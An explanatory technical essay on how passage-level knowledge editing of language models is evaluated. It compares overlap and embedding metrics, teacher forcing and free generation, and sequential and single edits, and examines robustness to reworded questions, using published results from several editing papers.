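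F1 is never larger than the plain average of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over many questions, which gives a simple check on reported scores. In one row of Zhou and colleagues' results, for UnKE on Qwen2.5, precision is 17.69 and recall is 17.14, but F1 is 35.47. That F1 and the figure next to it appear again later in the row, under another version of the test, so this looks like a copying error.

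When the reference is the whole passage, recall and F1 stay close as long as the model stops at the end. If it recites all 59 words and then adds 59 of its own, recall is still 1.00 but F1 falls to 0.67. It therefore matters whether the recitation scores in the main benchmarks are based on recall or F1, but Deng and colleagues do not say which, and neither do Jiang and colleagues in describing their metrics.

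The scores in Deng and colleagues' main table suggest that its ROUGE figures are recall rather than F1. When they edited Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, rewording the question lowered BLEU from 74.77 to 67.79, but ROUGE-1 went from 85.39 to 85.54 and ROUGE-2 from 83.46 to 83.48. This would happen if the model still produced as much of the passage but added more of its own text around it, because extra words lower F1 and BLEU, which is based on precision, but not recall. The evidence is indirect and comes from one editing method, so it doesn't settle the question. If ROUGE is recall in this table, a long output that recites the passage and then adds unsupported claims could still score high.

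### Comparing vectors instead of words

Word overlap gives "came out" no credit for meaning the same as "published". BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by replacing exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "firm" in the title of a novel gets a different vector from "firm" in "a firm handshake". After scaling all vectors to length 1, the dot product of two of them is their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way. With vectors xᵢ for the reference and yⱼ for the output, the score is

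recall = (1/r) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision = (1/c) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

and F1 combines the two as before. The matching is greedy: each token simply takes its most similar counterpart in the other text, even if another token has already taken the same one. Users can also choose to give rare words more weight than common ones.

In the running example, this should help the true output. Order no longer counts directly, so "John Grisham" and "The Firm" can both be matched to their counterparts, and "came out" can match "published" to some degree. It helps much less with the wrong name, because "Scott" and "Turow" will match "John" and "Grisham", which are also parts of a novelist's name in the same place in the sentence. With invented similarities of 1 for each of the nine unchanged words and 0.5 for each of the two changed words, the false output would score (9 + 2 × 0.5)/11, or 0.91, which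 is higher than its ROUGE-1.

Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. With RoBERTa-large, the usual model for English, even unrelated sentences typically score above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional rescaling, (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the raw score and b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.83, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41 and a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.71. Rescaling doesn't change how systems rank, but readers need to know whether a study used it before they interpret the size of its scores.

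Sentence-embedding cosine is cruder, because the encoder (the embedding model) produces only one vector for each whole text, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The relevant encoder for passage editing is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that averages its token vectors into one list of 384 numbers. Its developers trained it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, so that search programs could find related texts. It is good at recognising that two texts have the same subject, but one wrong surname among 85 words barely changes the average.

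By default, this encoder also cuts off its input after 256 word pieces. That is enough for most passages in UnKEBench and the counterfactual parts of AKEW, but many of the longer texts in WikiUpdate must come close to the limit or exceed it, and the longest entry in EditEverything is well over it. A model could get everything past the limit wrong without lowering its score.

Because the encoder responds mainly to subject matter, embedding scores in practice start well above zero. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on UnKEBench, editing Llama3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT raises its score from 63.18 to 76.21. This closes about a third of the gap between the unedited model's score and 100, which is much less progress than a reader would infer from 76.21 alone. The same edits raise ROUGE-L from 23.67 to 30.49, closing less than a tenth of the gap.

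### Two different scores under the name "BERT Score"

Deng and colleagues label a column in their results "Bert-Score", but their text describes a different method, comparing the two texts with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and they don't cite the BERTScore paper. The README of their code repository, TrustedLLM's *UnKE*, gives an evaluation command that takes the file of model outputs and the path to the same encoder. Neither the paper nor the README gives the formula, but the standard way to use this encoder is to take the cosine of whole-text vectors.

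The low scores fit this too. The broken fine-tuned model has a "Bert-Score" of 2.56. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities, so a score that close to zero is hard to get, at least without rescaling. But the cosine between whole-text vectors can easily be near zero when the texts are unrelated.

Later studies have kept the name and in several cases added a citation to the original BERTScore:

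| Study | What it describes | What the output is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Similarity by all-MiniLM-L6-v2, under the heading "Bert-Score" | The passage |
| Jiang and colleagues | "BERT Score", citing the original, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 named in the appendix | The passage, and short answers for sub-questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cosine similarity of contextual word embeddings | Short answers |
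| Liu and colleagues (*ManiEdit*) | BERTScore, citing the original | The passage, and short answers for sub-questions |

Jiang and colleagues almost certainly computed the same score as Deng and colleagues, because they name the same encoder and the two studies' results are close where they overlap. For UnKE on UnKEBench, Deng and colleagues report 99.61 with the original questions and 93.09 with the reworded ones, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Jiang and colleagues report 98.34 and 93.38, using Llama3-8B-Instruct. Readers can compare these figures across the two papers, allowing for the different models.

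Zhou and colleagues' description fits the real BERTScore, which compares word vectors. But they present the score as taken from the two earlier studies, which used whole-text vectors. Some of their averages are also as low as 31.47, which is lower than raw BERTScore goes with the usual English model. They may have rescaled the scores, used another model or computed the sentence cosine. In any case, their figures are not comparable with the other two studies' recitation scores, because Zhou and colleagues compare outputs with short answers rather than passages.

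The embedding scores in *ManiEdit* probably come from sentence vectors as well. One editor, RECT, scores exactly 0.00 on the MQuAKE part of AKEW, although its outputs have a ROUGE-L of 8.88 and so can't be empty. Raw BERTScore would be far above zero for any such text. A rescaled BERTScore could be that low, but then ManiEdit's own score of 76.63 on UnKEBench would be surprisingly high for a ROUGE-L of only 39.43. Deng and colleagues report a similar combination for ROME, with a ROUGE-L of 45.05 and an embedding score of 76.52 that comes from the sentence encoder.

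Even so, the *ManiEdit* figures aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier papers. Deng and colleagues restored the model's original weights after every edit, whereas Liu and colleagues put up to 500 passages into the same model, one after another, and tested it with those edits in place. UnKE's score on UnKEBench with Llama3-8B-Instruct is 98.34 in Jiang and colleagues' table and 1.26 in Liu and colleagues'. Most of that gap must come from the long series of edits, whichever similarity score each paper used.

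Within one table the name matters less, since every editor is scored the same way, but the choice between overlap and embedding scores still affects the result. On Llama3-8B-Instruct and the CounterFact passages, ManiEdit leads the next-best editor, MOSE, by 27.81 points on the embedding score and by 6.59 on ROUGE-L. On the MQuAKE passages with the original questions, ManiEdit leads on the embedding score, 71.51 to 63.48, but MOSE leads on ROUGE-L, 37.97 to 30.03.

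## Does the edited model give the passage back when asked the edit question?

Papers on passage editing usually report passage recall first. The best editing methods now score close to 100, at least when researchers edit only one new passage into the model. How informative that score is depends on how they run the test.

### One passage at a time

Most studies follow the procedure of Deng and colleagues, who edited one passage into the model, asked the edit question, let the model write its answer and compared the answer with the passage. They then restored the original weights before editing in the next passage. On UnKEBench this produces a thousand edited models, each with one new passage, and the recall score is the average over all of them.

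When a model writes freely, chance normally affects which tokens it draws. Deng and colleagues all but removed chance by setting the temperature to 0.001. A model gives every possible token i a raw score zᵢ, and the temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, a token whose raw score is 0.01 higher than another's is about 1 percent more likely to be chosen. At T = 0.001, the same gap makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so the model nearly always outputs the highest-scoring token.

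Sampling near zero temperature makes the results repeatable, but it hides how strongly the model favors the passage, because the right token only has to be slightly more probable than any other. Suppose each of the 59 words about *The Firm* has a probability of 0.6. Near zero temperature, the model recites the passage without error every time. At a temperature of 1, it would do so about once in 12 trillion attempts.

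Real edits may be less extreme, but the gap can still be large. In *ManiEdit*, Liu and colleagues stop fine-tuning on a passage once the training loss reaches 0.1. If this is the usual loss, the average of −log P per token, then a 100-token passage has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, yet the model could still recite it word for word in the test.

### Feeding the model the right words

Much of the older work on triples used teacher forcing instead of free generation. In this method, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, researchers append the correct answer to the question and run the model once over the whole text. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written something different.

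Suppose an edited model would write "Scott" where the passage about *The Firm* has "John". In free generation, the model continues from "Scott", so it probably writes "Turow" next, and the rest of the answer may be about Turow's books. Under teacher forcing, the model is given "John" before it predicts the next word, so "Grisham" is easy to predict and the error affects only one word.

Editors also train this way. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, write the usual training loss for a passage y of n tokens and a question x as

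L = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Every term is computed given the correct earlier tokens. A teacher-forced test with the edit question therefore measures nearly the same thing the editor just optimised.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much such choices matter, using short answers rather than passages. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets. For example, the target answer to the question of whom Grete Stern married is "Horacio Coppola". They used six editors to edit three models on questions the unedited models had got wrong, then scored the results in two ways.

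The first method followed common practice in editing research. The model got only the question, teacher forcing supplied the earlier tokens of the target answer, and the score was the share of the target's tokens that the model matched. In the second method, the model got an instruction before the question and wrote freely until it stopped by itself, and a model judge decided whether the answer was correct. Average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6 percent with the first method and 38.9 percent with the second. On the older datasets, it fell from 95.6 to 43.8 percent (ZsRE) and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent (CounterFact).

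We can't attribute the whole drop to teacher forcing, because four things changed at once. Yang and colleagues therefore varied each one separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. The table shows reliability, in percent, when only teacher forcing changes. FT-M fine-tunes a single layer, while GRACE and WISE keep edits in added memory.

| Editor | Bare question, teacher forcing | Bare question, free generation | With instruction, teacher forcing | With instruction, free generation |
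|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 41.2 | 3.6 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 59.2 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers the score by an average of 4 points when the prompt is the bare question, and by 19 when an instruction comes before it. This makes sense, because the instruction makes the prompt less like the one used in the edit. The model is then more likely to make a first mistake, which leads to others in free generation.

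Where the output ended mattered even more. With free generation, the bare question and a model judge, average reliability was 90.6 percent when Yang and colleagues cut the output at the length of the target, but 29.8 percent when the model had to stop by itself. FT-M fell from 100 to 20.2 percent. Many outputs began with the right answer and then went wrong. One continued the correct "April 1st" into "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and another repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Whether the second is a failed edit is debatable, since the model did produce the right name. But a user would see the whole output, and nobody can cut it to the length of the correct answer without already knowing that answer.

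Recall scores on UnKEBench come from free generation, so teacher forcing can't explain why they are high. Overlong answers could explain it if the ROUGE scores are recall and not F1, but extra text lowers BLEU, and UnKE has a BLEU of 98.63 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At least for the best editors, then, the output seems to be the passage and little else.

### How recall rose

The table gives ROUGE-L for the edit question on UnKEBench, with one passage edited into the model at a time. The Llama-2 scores are from Deng and colleagues, the μKE scores are from Su and colleagues, and the other Llama3 and Qwen2.5 scores are from Jiang and colleagues.

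| Editor | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 40.96 | 30.49 | 38.04 |
| ROME | 45.05 | 23.74 | 31.52 |
| LoRA | 85.09 | | |
| AdaLoRA | 92.17 | | |
| UnKE | 98.73 | 93.33 | 91.01 |
| AnyEdit | | 92.96 | 94.89 |
| AnyEdit* | | 99.68 | 98.82 |
| μKE | | 91.75 | 97.02 |
| μKE* | | 99.79 | 99.24 |

All of these editors except LoRA and AdaLoRA are based on shifting a hidden state, the vector that each layer of the network computes at each token. The editor picks a layer and a position in the prompt, then searches for a shift to the hidden state there that makes the target text probable. It then changes the weights so that the layer computes the shifted state directly.

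ROME and MEMIT normally make the shift at the last token of the subject, such as "France" in a question about France. Passages have no marked subject, so the adapted versions use the last token of the question. When Deng and colleagues made only this change in a test on single facts, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.90 to 44.10 percent. Some of the older editors' poor recall may therefore come from this adaptation rather than the length of the passages.

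UnKE also makes a single shift, at the last token of the question, but it trains a whole layer to produce it. That one shift has to trigger the entire passage. AnyEdit instead makes a separate shift before each chunk of the passage and fits it to that chunk alone. Su and colleagues object that an early shift also affects everything the model writes later, so in μKE they fit each shift to the next chunk and all the chunks after it, giving nearer chunks more weight. The starred versions train a full layer, as UnKE does, while the plain versions use a formula to calculate a change to part of a layer.

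LoRA and AdaLoRA, which are general training methods, reached 85 and 92 on Llama-2, so the purpose-built editors mattered less than the jump from about 41–45 to 98.7 suggests.

The top editors' ROUGE-L scores are too close together to rank them. On Llama3, μKE* leads AnyEdit* by 0.11 points, but when Su and colleagues reran plain AnyEdit, they got 90.36 on Llama3 and 91.68 on Qwen2.5, 2.60 and 3.21 points below the scores Jiang and colleagues reported. ROUGE-L can still show that an edit failed outright. For example, ROME scores 23.74 on Llama3, almost the same as the unedited model.

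The plain versions still differ in BLEU. Su and colleagues' headline improvement over AnyEdit, "up to 12.33%", matches the BLEU gap on Llama3 and UnKEBench, where μKE scored 90.24 and their rerun of AnyEdit scored 77.91. The ROUGE-L gap was only 1.39 points. On the CounterFact passages, AnyEdit scored higher in ROUGE-L (95.51 to 93.76), but μKE scored higher in BLEU (94.72 to 86.34). AnyEdit may have reproduced more of the passage but added text at the end, or it may have made small errors that broke up the word sequences BLEU counts.

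### One question, one string

A near-perfect recall score shows that the edited model returns the passage when asked the edit question, but not how it would respond to any other prompt.

UnKE's training objective has three terms. The first trains the chosen layer to produce the new hidden state at the last token of the edit question. The second keeps the hidden states at the question's other tokens as they were, and the third does the same for a sample of ordinary text. If the first term gets close to zero, the model recites the passage when asked the edit question. None of the terms involves a reworded question or a question about a single fact.

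A lookup table that stored each passage under its exact edit question would also score 100. GRACE works similarly. It leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps a list of hidden states, each paired with a replacement vector. When a new prompt produces a hidden state close enough to one on the list, GRACE inserts the replacement. In *ManiEdit*, Liu and colleagues put all 354 MQuAKE passages into Llama3-8B-Instruct one after another. GRACE had the best recall of all the editors, with a ROUGE-L of 52.57 against 30.03 for ManiEdit, but it scored only 21.13 when they reworded the questions.

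Recall can also stay high while other abilities decline, so measuring recall alone can miss the decline. Deng and colleagues used UnKE to edit several passages into Llama-2 in one step. When they went from one passage to 64, recall (ROUGE-L) rose slightly, from 98.73 to 99.48, but the score on reworded questions fell from 77.70 to 60.50.

### When edits accumulate

Restoring the weights after every edit gives a clean measurement of that edit. In practice, however, keeping a model up to date means adding each edit on top of the earlier ones, so the model must still recall the first passage after the second edit and after the hundredth.

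Editing 64 passages in one step is easier than editing them one after another, because a single round of training can account for all of them. When edits are made in sequence, each one changes weights that earlier passages depend on, and UnKE's objective doesn't protect those passages. Deng and colleagues found that every method they tested got worse over 64 successive edits, although UnKE held up best.

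In the hybrid-policy paper of August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested longer sequences of edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asking about the passages only after making all the edits. For their passage-level score, they used a model judge instead of ROUGE-L. The judge checks what share of the claims in an answer the passage supports. This test is also harder than reciting the passage on cue because the edit uses only a bare instruction, and AnyEdit scores just 36.3 after a single edit.

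| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19.2 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| AnyEdit | 36.3 | 18.2 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| UnKE | 34.0 | 18.3 | 11.9 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| COIN, reimplemented | 71.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 44.8 |
| FT-M | 36.6 | 41.3 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 37.9 |
| LoRA with HPSE | 73.3 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 32.5 |

HPSE is the paper's own training method, in which the model learns partly from its own answers, corrected by a copy that has the passage in its prompt. With LoRA, it has the best score in the table after one edit but falls below plain FT-M after 100, so single-edit scores predict poorly which editor will still do well after many edits. AnyEdit loses nearly all of its score between 10 and 100 edits, while COIN loses only about four points. Liu and colleagues had to write their own version of COIN, without its extra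 training data, so the original might do better or worse. Differences of a few points probably mean little, since FT-M scores higher after ten edits than after one.

Edited models often fail to return short answers too. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits using QAEdit questions, let the edited models generate answers freely, and had a model judge the answers. FT-M averaged 40.5 percent across three models. They report an average of 9.3 percent for the other editors, but this figure seems to include FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is less than 3 percent.

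To see how the losses build up, they also edited 100 facts into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT in five batches of 20, retesting all the earlier batches after each new one. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell sharply as more batches were added, and the later batches were less successful from the start.

ManiEdit tries to prevent both problems. It steers each weight change away from directions that would affect earlier edits, and it penalises changes that would disturb the model's handling of ordinary text. Liu and colleagues compared it with other editors after 500 successive passages from UnKEBench. These are the ROUGE-L scores for the edit questions:

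| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 8.12 | 1.12 |
| AnyEdit | 15.94 | 14.40 |
| MEMIT | 16.89 | 1.18 |
| MOSE | 31.72 | 31.76 |
| ManiEdit | 39.43 | 37.30 |

ManiEdit is the best of these by a clear margin, but its recall is still low. Its score on Qwen2.5 is about the same as MEMIT's on that model after a single edit. On both models, ManiEdit closes less than a fifth of the gap between the unedited model's score and 100.

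UnKE, AnyEdit and MEMIT score below the unedited models, so they have damaged the models as well as losing the new passages. After 100 edits with AnyEdit, Qwen2.5 got 0 percent on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, Qwen2.5 got 81.9 percent on RTE, compared with 81.2 before any edits, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 70.4 to 64.9 percent.

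Liu and colleagues then doubled the sequence to 1,000 passages on Llama3. ManiEdit's ROUGE-L fell from 37.30 to 34.99. MOSE's fell from 31.76 to 20.57, which is below the score of a model that had never seen the passages.

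## Does recall survive when the question changes?

Recall scores come from asking the edit question in the exact words used during the edit. Users will word their questions differently, so most studies also ask a reworded question and compare that answer with the passage. They call this a paraphrase test, but it covers only one of the four things "paraphrase" can mean here.

### What gets reworded

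| What changes | Example with the passage about *The Firm* |
|---|---|
| The test question | Asking for a "plot summary" when the edit question asked what the plot is |
| The expected answer | Accepting "Grisham's thriller about a young lawyer" in place of the passage's own words |
| The training text | Editing the model with several versions of the passage |
| The route to the passage | Editing with "Introduce the novel" and then asking about its genre |

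The standard test rewords the question and changes nothing else. UnKEBench has one reworded question per passage, and each had to pass the 0.9 similarity filter.

Since the expected answer is still the passage, word for word, a model that answers in its own words loses points. Deng and colleagues show how many. With the passage in its prompt, an unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat did very well on the sub-questions, but its ROUGE-L was only 39.37 on the edit questions and 35.78 on the reworded ones. UnKE scored less than half as well on the sub-questions but got 77.70 on the same reworded questions. The standard test therefore measures whether the model still recites the passage when asked a new question, which is narrower than whether it can still convey what the passage says.

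Rewording the training text is an editing method rather than a test, so it matters more for explaining why models miss facts. Changing how the model is prompted for the passage does test recall, but researchers have mostly tried this on single facts. For example, when Yang and colleagues put an instruction before the question, several editing methods that had looked nearly perfect did much worse.

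*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measures generalisation with reworded prompts and separately tests the edit with prompts that raise doubt. One of these contains the question and the new answer, followed by an objection that the answer can't be right and an instruction to think again. Another restates the old fact and includes a ready-made apology for the confusion. A failure on these prompts is hard to interpret without testing some facts from ordinary training in the same way, because the model might abandon those too.

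### How far the scores fall

The table gives ROUGE-L scores on UnKEBench, with one passage edited into the model at a time. The Llama-2 results are from Deng and colleagues, and the others are from Jiang and colleagues.

| Model | Editor | Edit question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | UnKE | 98.73 | 77.70 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdaLoRA | 92.17 | 76.53 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LoRA | 85.09 | 85.33 |
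| Llama3-8B-Instruct | UnKE | 93.33 | 78.42 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | AnyEdit | 92.96 | 95.60 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | AnyEdit* | 99.68 | 85.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | UnKE | 91.01 | 67.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AnyEdit | 94.89 | 79.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AnyEdit* | 98.82 | 82.60 |

UnKE loses between 15 and 24 points, even though the rewordings are mild. Its BLEU on Llama-2 falls by about as much, from 98.63 to 76.85. The embedding score falls only from 99.61 to 93.09, so a reader who saw only that score would hardly notice a problem.

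LoRA's ROUGE-L doesn't fall at all when the question is reworded. It is well behind UnKE with the edit question but more than seven points ahead with the reworded one. BLEU reverses that order, which fits the earlier sign that LoRA's outputs contain extra text around the passage. AdaLoRA also trains small added matrices but loses almost 16 points in ROUGE-L, so this way of training alone doesn't explain LoRA's stability.

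AnyEdit's result on Llama3 is odd. Its ROUGE-L is higher with the reworded question (95.60) than with the question used in the edit, while its embedding score falls from 97.76 to 96.60. No other editor that recites well gains more than a fraction of a point from rewording. The 95.60 may be a mistake, so it would be unwise to base a claim about generalisation on it.

There is a more general reason for caution. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen ran UnKE and the full-layer version of AnyEdit again on the same models and passages:

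| Editor and model | Edit question, Jiang | Edit question, rerun | Reworded, Jiang | Reworded, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE, Llama3 | 93.33 | 93.32 | 78.42 | 79.28 |
| AnyEdit*, Llama3 | 99.68 | 99.48 | 85.75 | 77.62 |
| UnKE, Qwen2.5 | 91.01 | 90.49 | 67.00 | 51.29 |
| AnyEdit*, Qwen2.5 | 98.82 | 96.99 | 82.60 | 51.33 |

The original and rerun scores for the edit question agree to within two points. For the reworded question on Qwen2.5, they differ by 16 points for UnKE and 31 for AnyEdit*. Jiang and colleagues give margins of about 0.3 points for these scores, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Some difference in set-up, perhaps in prompt formatting, must affect reworded questions far more than the edit question. This difference also changes the conclusion, because AnyEdit* beats UnKE by 15.60 points on reworded questions with Qwen2.5 in the original results but by only 0.04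 in the rerun.

Fine-tuning with the settings that Xiong, Tan and Chen recommend did much better. On Llama3 it scored 99.97 with the edit question and 97.07 with the reworded one. The outputs on unrelated subjects changed only slightly more than they did with UnKE, so the model doesn't seem to be reciting the passage in response to every question.

Every method does much worse on the CounterFact part of AKEW. When the questions are reworded, UnKE's ROUGE-L on Llama3 falls from 96.37 to 32.89 and AnyEdit*'s from 99.98 to 45.31. An unedited Llama3 also falls, from 15.74 to 5.52, so it is fairer to compare how much of the gap between the unedited model's score and 100 an edit closes. UnKE closes 96 percent of it with the original questions and 29 percent with the reworded ones. On UnKEBench, the figures are 91 and 72 percent. The CounterFact rewordings are therefore a much harder test, though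 if they call for a short answer, a low score may be partly due to using the passage as the reference.

The recommended fine-tuning's score also fell on these questions, from 99.99 to 65.51. AdaLoRA with tuned settings scored higher, at 75.18, but on UnKEBench's reworded questions it scored far lower than fine-tuning, at 71.89 against 97.07. Which editor scores higher therefore depends on whose rewordings are used.

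A small drop can also be misleading. After 500 successive edits to Qwen2.5, Liu and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 39.43 for ManiEdit with the edit questions and 38.07 with the reworded ones. For MEMIT, the scores were 16.89 and 16.73. These models already recalled little when asked the edit questions, so the drop is informative only alongside the starting score.

### Why a few changed words matter

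UnKE makes its edit at the hidden state of the question's last token. A language model reads from left to right, so that state depends on every word of the question. Rewording the question changes the state, and whether the model still produces the passage depends on how far the trained response extends to similar states.

At the end of the subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT normally work, the state depends only on the name and whatever comes before it, which often changes less when someone rewords the question. Deng and colleagues' comparison of the two positions, on a set of single-fact edits called KEBench, also covered reworded questions:

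| Editor and position | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, end of subject | 77.90 | 68.40 |
| ROME, end of question | 44.10 | 23.60 |
| MEMIT, end of subject | 74.80 | 64.30 |
| MEMIT, end of question | 37.60 | 27.10 |

ROME keeps 88 percent of its accuracy when the question changes if it edits at the end of the subject, but only 54 percent if it edits at the end of the question. Position is only part of the explanation, because UnKE also edits at the end of the question and scored 94.30 on the original questions and 86.40 on the changed ones in the same data.

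*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the deeper cause is how editing methods search for the smallest change that forces the wanted output, much as an adversarial attack does. This, it argues, encourages shortcuts instead of a grasp of the meaning. The results for passages fit this explanation only partly. Most of UnKE's recitation survives rewording, whereas an edit tied to one exact string would fail on almost every rewording. But UnKE's recall works for a narrower range of questions than recall of ordinary knowledge, which a model can usually produce in answer to a question it has never seen.

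### Editing 64 passages together

Deng and colleagues' batch experiment, in which UnKE edits several passages into Llama-2 in one step, is one of the clearest demonstrations that recall, paraphrase generalisation and fact coverage are separate properties:

| Passages edited together | Edit question (ROUGE-L) | Reworded question (ROUGE-L) | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.73 | 77.70 | 42.49 |
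| 2 | 98.83 | 73.72 | 42.35 |
| 4 | 98.93 | 70.54 | 41.82 |
| 8 | 99.05 | 66.61 | 42.24 |
| 16 | 99.25 | 63.22 | 42.13 |
| 32 | 99.14 | 59.71 | 41.38 |
| 64 | 99.48 | 60.50 | 42.93 |

The 17-point loss on reworded questions builds steadily up to 32 passages, while the sub-question score varies by at most 1.6 points. Measuring only the sub-questions would therefore miss the loss, as would measuring only recall.

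Deng and colleagues call the loss on reworded questions slight, but it is seventeen points. They say it is expected because optimising more items at once weakens generalisation, and this explanation may be right. The layer has to keep 64 questions apart, so it may learn to respond to a narrower range of wordings for each one. Alternatively, a reworded question may sometimes bring up the wrong passage. Checking which passage the output most resembles would distinguish between these explanations.

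The flat sub-question score suggests that the ability of UnKE's models to answer sub-questions depends little on how widely the edit question can vary. The score is not simply the lowest an editor can get, since MEMIT scored 26.39 on the same measure and a badly fine-tuned model scored 8.74.

In another experiment, Deng and colleagues removed the part of UnKE's objective that protects the model's handling of ordinary text. The score on reworded questions rose from 77.70 to 83.20, while the sub-question score fell from 42.49 to 38.74. They present the removal as harmful, and it did harm sub-question performance and general ability, but every similarity score for the reworded questions improved. The same split appears between editors, with LoRA ahead of UnKE on reworded questions in ROUGE-L but behind it on sub-questions, by 34.49 to 42.49.

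### Editing with "Introduce X"

The hybrid-policy paper by Liu and colleagues changes the editing instruction for each passage to the word "Introduce" followed by a short phrase giving the passage's subject. They reasoned that someone updating a model may supply a text and say roughly what it is about, without knowing what users will ask. UnKEBench doesn't list the subject of each passage, so they had Google's Gemini model condense each passage into a phrase.

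The benchmark's edit question and its rewording then serve only as tests, and both are narrower than the instruction. A response to a request to introduce *The Firm* could include anything about the book, whereas the test questions are about its genre and plot. The model therefore has to connect a specific question with a text it learned with a general instruction.

As in the paper's test with successive edits, the score is the percentage of claims in an answer that the passage supports. The method, known as FActScore, has a model split the answer into separate claims first. These are the results after one edit:

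| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19.2 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| UnKE | 34.0 | 32.3 | 41.6 | 11.0 |
| AnyEdit | 36.3 | 34.0 | 50.9 | 33.0 |
| FT-M | 36.6 | 20.7 | 71.8 | 29.9 |
| COIN, reimplemented | 71.0 | 44.0 | 87.3 | 28.3 |

UnKE's 34.0 and its ROUGE-L of 91.01 on the same Qwen2.5 model measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the new prompt destroyed most of the recall. Liu and colleagues call the first score joint recall, but it is the percentage of the output's claims that the passage supports, which is a form of precision. The answer "The Firm is a legal thriller by John Grisham" would score 100, because the passage supports everything in it, although it contains only 9 of the passage's 59 words. A full recitation followed by an equal number of invented claims would score 50, although its ROUGE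 recall would be perfect.

Liu and colleagues don't report how the same models score when edited with the original question and graded by the same judge, so we can't tell how much the new prompt lowers the scores. The low scores do show that most of what UnKE's models wrote in answer to these questions did not come from the passage, which is a poor result for an editor whose models recite almost perfectly when given the edit question itself.

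Comparisons between editors are safer, because all of them face the same judge and questions. Plain LoRA scored 64.1 on Qwen2.5 and 66.3 on Qwen3, about twice UnKE's scores. UnKE had been well ahead of LoRA on Llama-2 when the test used the edit question. LoRA's advantage here is consistent with its stability under rewording, although the two studies used different models and probably different settings.

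Scores also differ widely between models. COIN scores 87.3 on Llama-3.1 and 28.3 on Gemma-2, and UnKE falls below MEMIT on Gemma-2. Liu and colleagues used the default settings for the existing editors, and neither Deng and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues had tested their editors on Gemma. Some of these low scores may be due to settings that don't suit the model.

### How many rewordings, and how different?

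A benchmark with one rewording per passage can measure average recall over many passages, but not how reliably the model recalls any one of them. The average is also ambiguous, since UnKE's 77.70 could mean that every recitation is missing about a fifth of its words, or that most are complete and the rest fail.

With reworded questions, UnKE's ROUGE-1 on Llama-2 is 78.62. If the missing words were scattered at random, about 62 percent (0.786²) of neighbouring word pairs would be recalled. The actual figure, ROUGE-2, is 70.66, so the missing words must be bunched together. Either some passages fail almost completely, or long stretches are missing from many. Publishing the spread of scores over the thousand passages would show which.

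For single facts, the usual paraphrase score already covers several wordings. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) defines it as average accuracy over rewordings of each prompt. But even with many wordings, an average can hide passages on which an editor fails completely. Suppose we ask about each passage in ten ways. An editor that succeeds with all ten wordings for 80 percent of the passages and with none for the rest has the same 80 percent average as an editor that succeeds with eight of the ten wordings for every passage.

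*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores that would distinguish these editors. Average accuracy is the share of all wordings answered correctly. Strict accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, and the third score is the share answered correctly in at least one. In the example, the first editor scores 80 percent on both strict accuracy and the at-least-one score, while the second scores zero on strict accuracy and 100 percent on the at-least-one score.

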